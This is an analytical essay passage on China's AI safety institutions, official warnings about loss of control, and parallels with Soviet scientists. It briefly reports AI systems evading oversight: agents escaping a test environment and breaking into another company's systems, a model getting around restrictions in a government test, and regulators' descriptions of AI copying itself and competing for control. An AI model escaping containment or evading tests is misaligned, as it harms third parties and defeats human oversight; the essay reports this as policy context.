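Britain invited China to a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the British and American governments each announced that they were creating an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese scientists said they wanted one for China too. The next month the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

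Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute, and some put up websites claiming to represent it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed a UN audience a slide about a similar network in September. No group won, and in February 2025 the competitors appeared together as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, but the Paris launch is well documented.

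The association's members include Tsinghua, Huang's academy in Beijing, Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai and two research centers under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures, and its best-known advocate is Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. She wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had provided it.

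CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, they found no sign that it had its own staff, research team or budget. The British institute had more than 100 employees and a budget of about £50 million a year. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself does not, and it has no known power to inspect a company's model or delay its release.

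The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Its founding statement also differs slightly. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to decide in advance which test result is too dangerous.

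Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA a real victory for scientists who had warned about AI for years, but they think the government supported it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. Velikhov's Committee of Soviet Scientists similarly gave Americans someone to talk to in 1983. But Velikhov's committee had a particular decision to influence, and it circulated its first drafts on SDI within months. CnAISDA's members have helped bring foreign ideas to China in other ways. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign voluntary safety commitments modeled on the ones from Seoul.

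### What officials have said about loss of control

Chinese officials began with a general demand for human control and later described how people might lose it.

| Date | Document | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from Xue's committee | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same demand, now from the top leader |
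| July 2024 | Central Committee decision | China should set up a system to oversee AI safety |
| September 2024 | Safety framework under the internet regulator | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | AI brings "unprecedented risks"; China needs monitoring, warnings and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Expanded safety framework | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
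| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers should be able to detect and block improper behavior |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Governments should keep improving measures against loss of control |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | AI might threaten human survival |

The May 2026 guidelines come closest to practical rules. They cover agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, and reserve the final decision for the user. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk, which could mean an agent that resists its makers or one that deletes the wrong files.

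Xi's speech in July drew more attention. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, said it contained his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse. But he spent much of the speech on open technology and help for developing countries, and he welcomed a new Chinese-led organization for AI cooperation. Immediately after saying that AI must stay under human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", evidently a complaint about American export controls.

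The day before the speech, *Qiushi*, the party's leading theory journal, published an essay on human control. Arcesati interpreted it as a call for people to keep their own judgment and power in a world full of AI, which is a wider concern than runaway machines. She was not sure that Chinese leaders were worried about the same thing as foreign safety researchers.

On 16 November *Qiushi* published a much more explicit essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and might even threaten human survival. Gao and Huang had used the same idea in 2021.

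This passage is one sentence in a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay's practical advice is much milder. It recommends starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as disaster relief and weather warnings, and it does not propose slowing AI development. The essay quotes Xi at length and does not name any scientists.

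### Scientists, diplomacy or the party's own fears

The case for the scientists' influence is that they raised these risks first, some of them advise the government, and official wording gradually came closer to theirs. Singer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. Triolo, who attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and wrote that a leading safety researcher had joked that they "could have been written by me".

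Diplomacy also explains much of this record. Sheehan noted that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rules on AI, so they had reason to attend the Bletchley summit and sign its declaration even if they did not share its worries. The November essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). An essay about shared dangers would have prepared party members for such an agreement. However, *Qiushi*'s website republished the warning about human survival on 27 November, after the summit, so its editors had not used it only for the summit.

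The leaders also had their own reasons to worry. The party wants control over anything powerful, and AI systems had recently evaded their developers' and testers' restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions in a British government test. Xiaomeng Lu, another of DigiChina's specialists, thinks Chinese officials paid little attention to the safety of Chinese models while the models were far behind, and became more interested as the models caught up. These events may explain the sharper tone in November, but the regulators had described self-copying AI nearly two years earlier.

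Experts who attended the same conference disagreed about what the official words meant. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive answers out of chatbots. He expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress. Triolo saw a quickly growing network of safety institutions. Their accounts partly concern different groups, since Graylin describes regulators and companies and Triolo mostly describes research institutes.

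Graylin's view is hard to reconcile with the regulators' 2024 and 2025 frameworks, which describe loss of control in detail. But he is more convincing about what companies have to do. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. In the same month that *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion, jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

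Nobody has found a Chinese document on AI like the 1986 report by Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, whose call for faster nuclear tests can be traced to the country's leader and then to funding. AI scientists probably supplied the vocabulary for China's official warnings about AI, and they certainly built the institutions that now discuss those warnings abroad. Xi has gained from both, because they make China look responsible without requiring it to give up much. A decision to delay a profitable Chinese model because it had failed a safety test would be better evidence that he had accepted the scientists' argument.

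### Limits on travel, speech and contact

In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The advice probably affects company engineers more than professors like Yao and Zeng, who have continued to take part in international discussions. This is a problem for safety work because the engineers know the most about the newest models.

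Scientists can say a good deal in public until the party settles its position. Logogram thinks that experts avoid contradicting party policy and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote, but that what they choose to discuss within those limits is still some evidence of their views. Many of the warnings were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and received no publicity abroad, so they were probably not meant to mislead foreigners. Some experts may have wanted to seem farsighted or had a commercial interest. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who has warned about unreliable systems for years, is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for them.

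Some of the boldest statements were also convenient for the government. In 2023 Zeng and Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. American companies led the field, so a pause would have given Chinese companies time to catch up. Khrushchev approved Sakharov's 1958 article on fallout for a similar reason. But by 2026 a pause would also have stopped Chinese companies. When the American developer Anthropic called for slower progress that September, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. A Chinese scientist would now need more courage to support such a call.

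The researchers also depend on the state for money and position. Party officials generally run the universities, and city governments support the main laboratories. Even successful companies may need official help. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

The United States has also made cooperation harder. It placed Huang's academy on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organizations, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research. Some American officials fear that technical cooperation on safety would also help China build better models or weapons. This fear is reasonable, since a method for making a model more reliable can make it more useful to an army. But the restrictions also keep away some of the people Americans would need to consult about Chinese models.

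Chinese companies told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them buy more advanced chips, because laboratories short of computing power skimp on testing. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so. More chips would let them test more, but they could use the chips to train larger models instead.

### How their position compares with that of the Soviet physicists

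Sakharov and Velikhov worked for the state, which also controlled every other institution that could have employed them. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou also work for public institutions, but companies build most of China's leading models. A Chinese engineer who loses one job can look for another, which a Soviet bomb designer could not do. But most of the Chinese scientists who advise the government do not build the systems they warn about. Velikhov's doubts about laser weapons were taken seriously because he had made powerful lasers. Zhou is the most like him in this respect, and works alongside companies that, according to Graylin, treat safety mainly as a matter of following the rules.

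AI research is also far less secret than nuclear weapons work was. In 1986 American seismologists needed Velikhov's help, and Gorbachev's silence, to set up instruments near a Soviet test site. Forty years later British researchers could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it. Chinese scientists can support a warning with published results, whereas Velikhov could not mention the Soviet space weapons he had reviewed. This openness may not last, as Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was considering limits on exports of the country's most advanced models. Military uses of AI are already secret, and if the leadership has ordered a classified review like the one Velikhov chaired, outsiders have not seen it.

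Stalin could not have built a bomb without Kurchatov and his colleagues, and this protected even Landau, whom the police overheard calling the system fascist. Xi needs AI for economic growth and military strength, but he does not need any one professor. Engineers may matter more to him. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met both the premier and Xi soon after the company's success in January 2025. Yao's best protection is probably that he trains the people companies and laboratories want to hire.

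Foreign colleagues can meet Chinese AI researchers much more easily than they could meet Soviet weapons designers. Yao and Zhou spent much of their careers in the United States, which no physicist at Arzamas-16 could have done. But the contacts may be less useful to the Chinese side than Velikhov's were to him. He could bring Gorbachev an American offer to put instruments in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and he had allies in Congress who wanted the same test ban. Chinese scientists mostly meet Americans who have little influence on U.S. AI policy.

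The penalty for open dissent is the hardest point to compare, because no prominent Chinese AI scientist appears to have broken with the government over AI. These scientists' relations with the state are close to what Solingen called happy convergence. Yao kept his post after saying that AI might eliminate humanity, since he was not accusing the party of anything. Sakharov likewise argued against nuclear tests for ten years and still received medals. He lost his clearance in 1968, after publishing an essay that linked the danger of war to the way his country was governed. A Chinese scientist would run a similar risk by arguing that censorship makes AI more dangerous because it keeps experts from reporting what has gone wrong.
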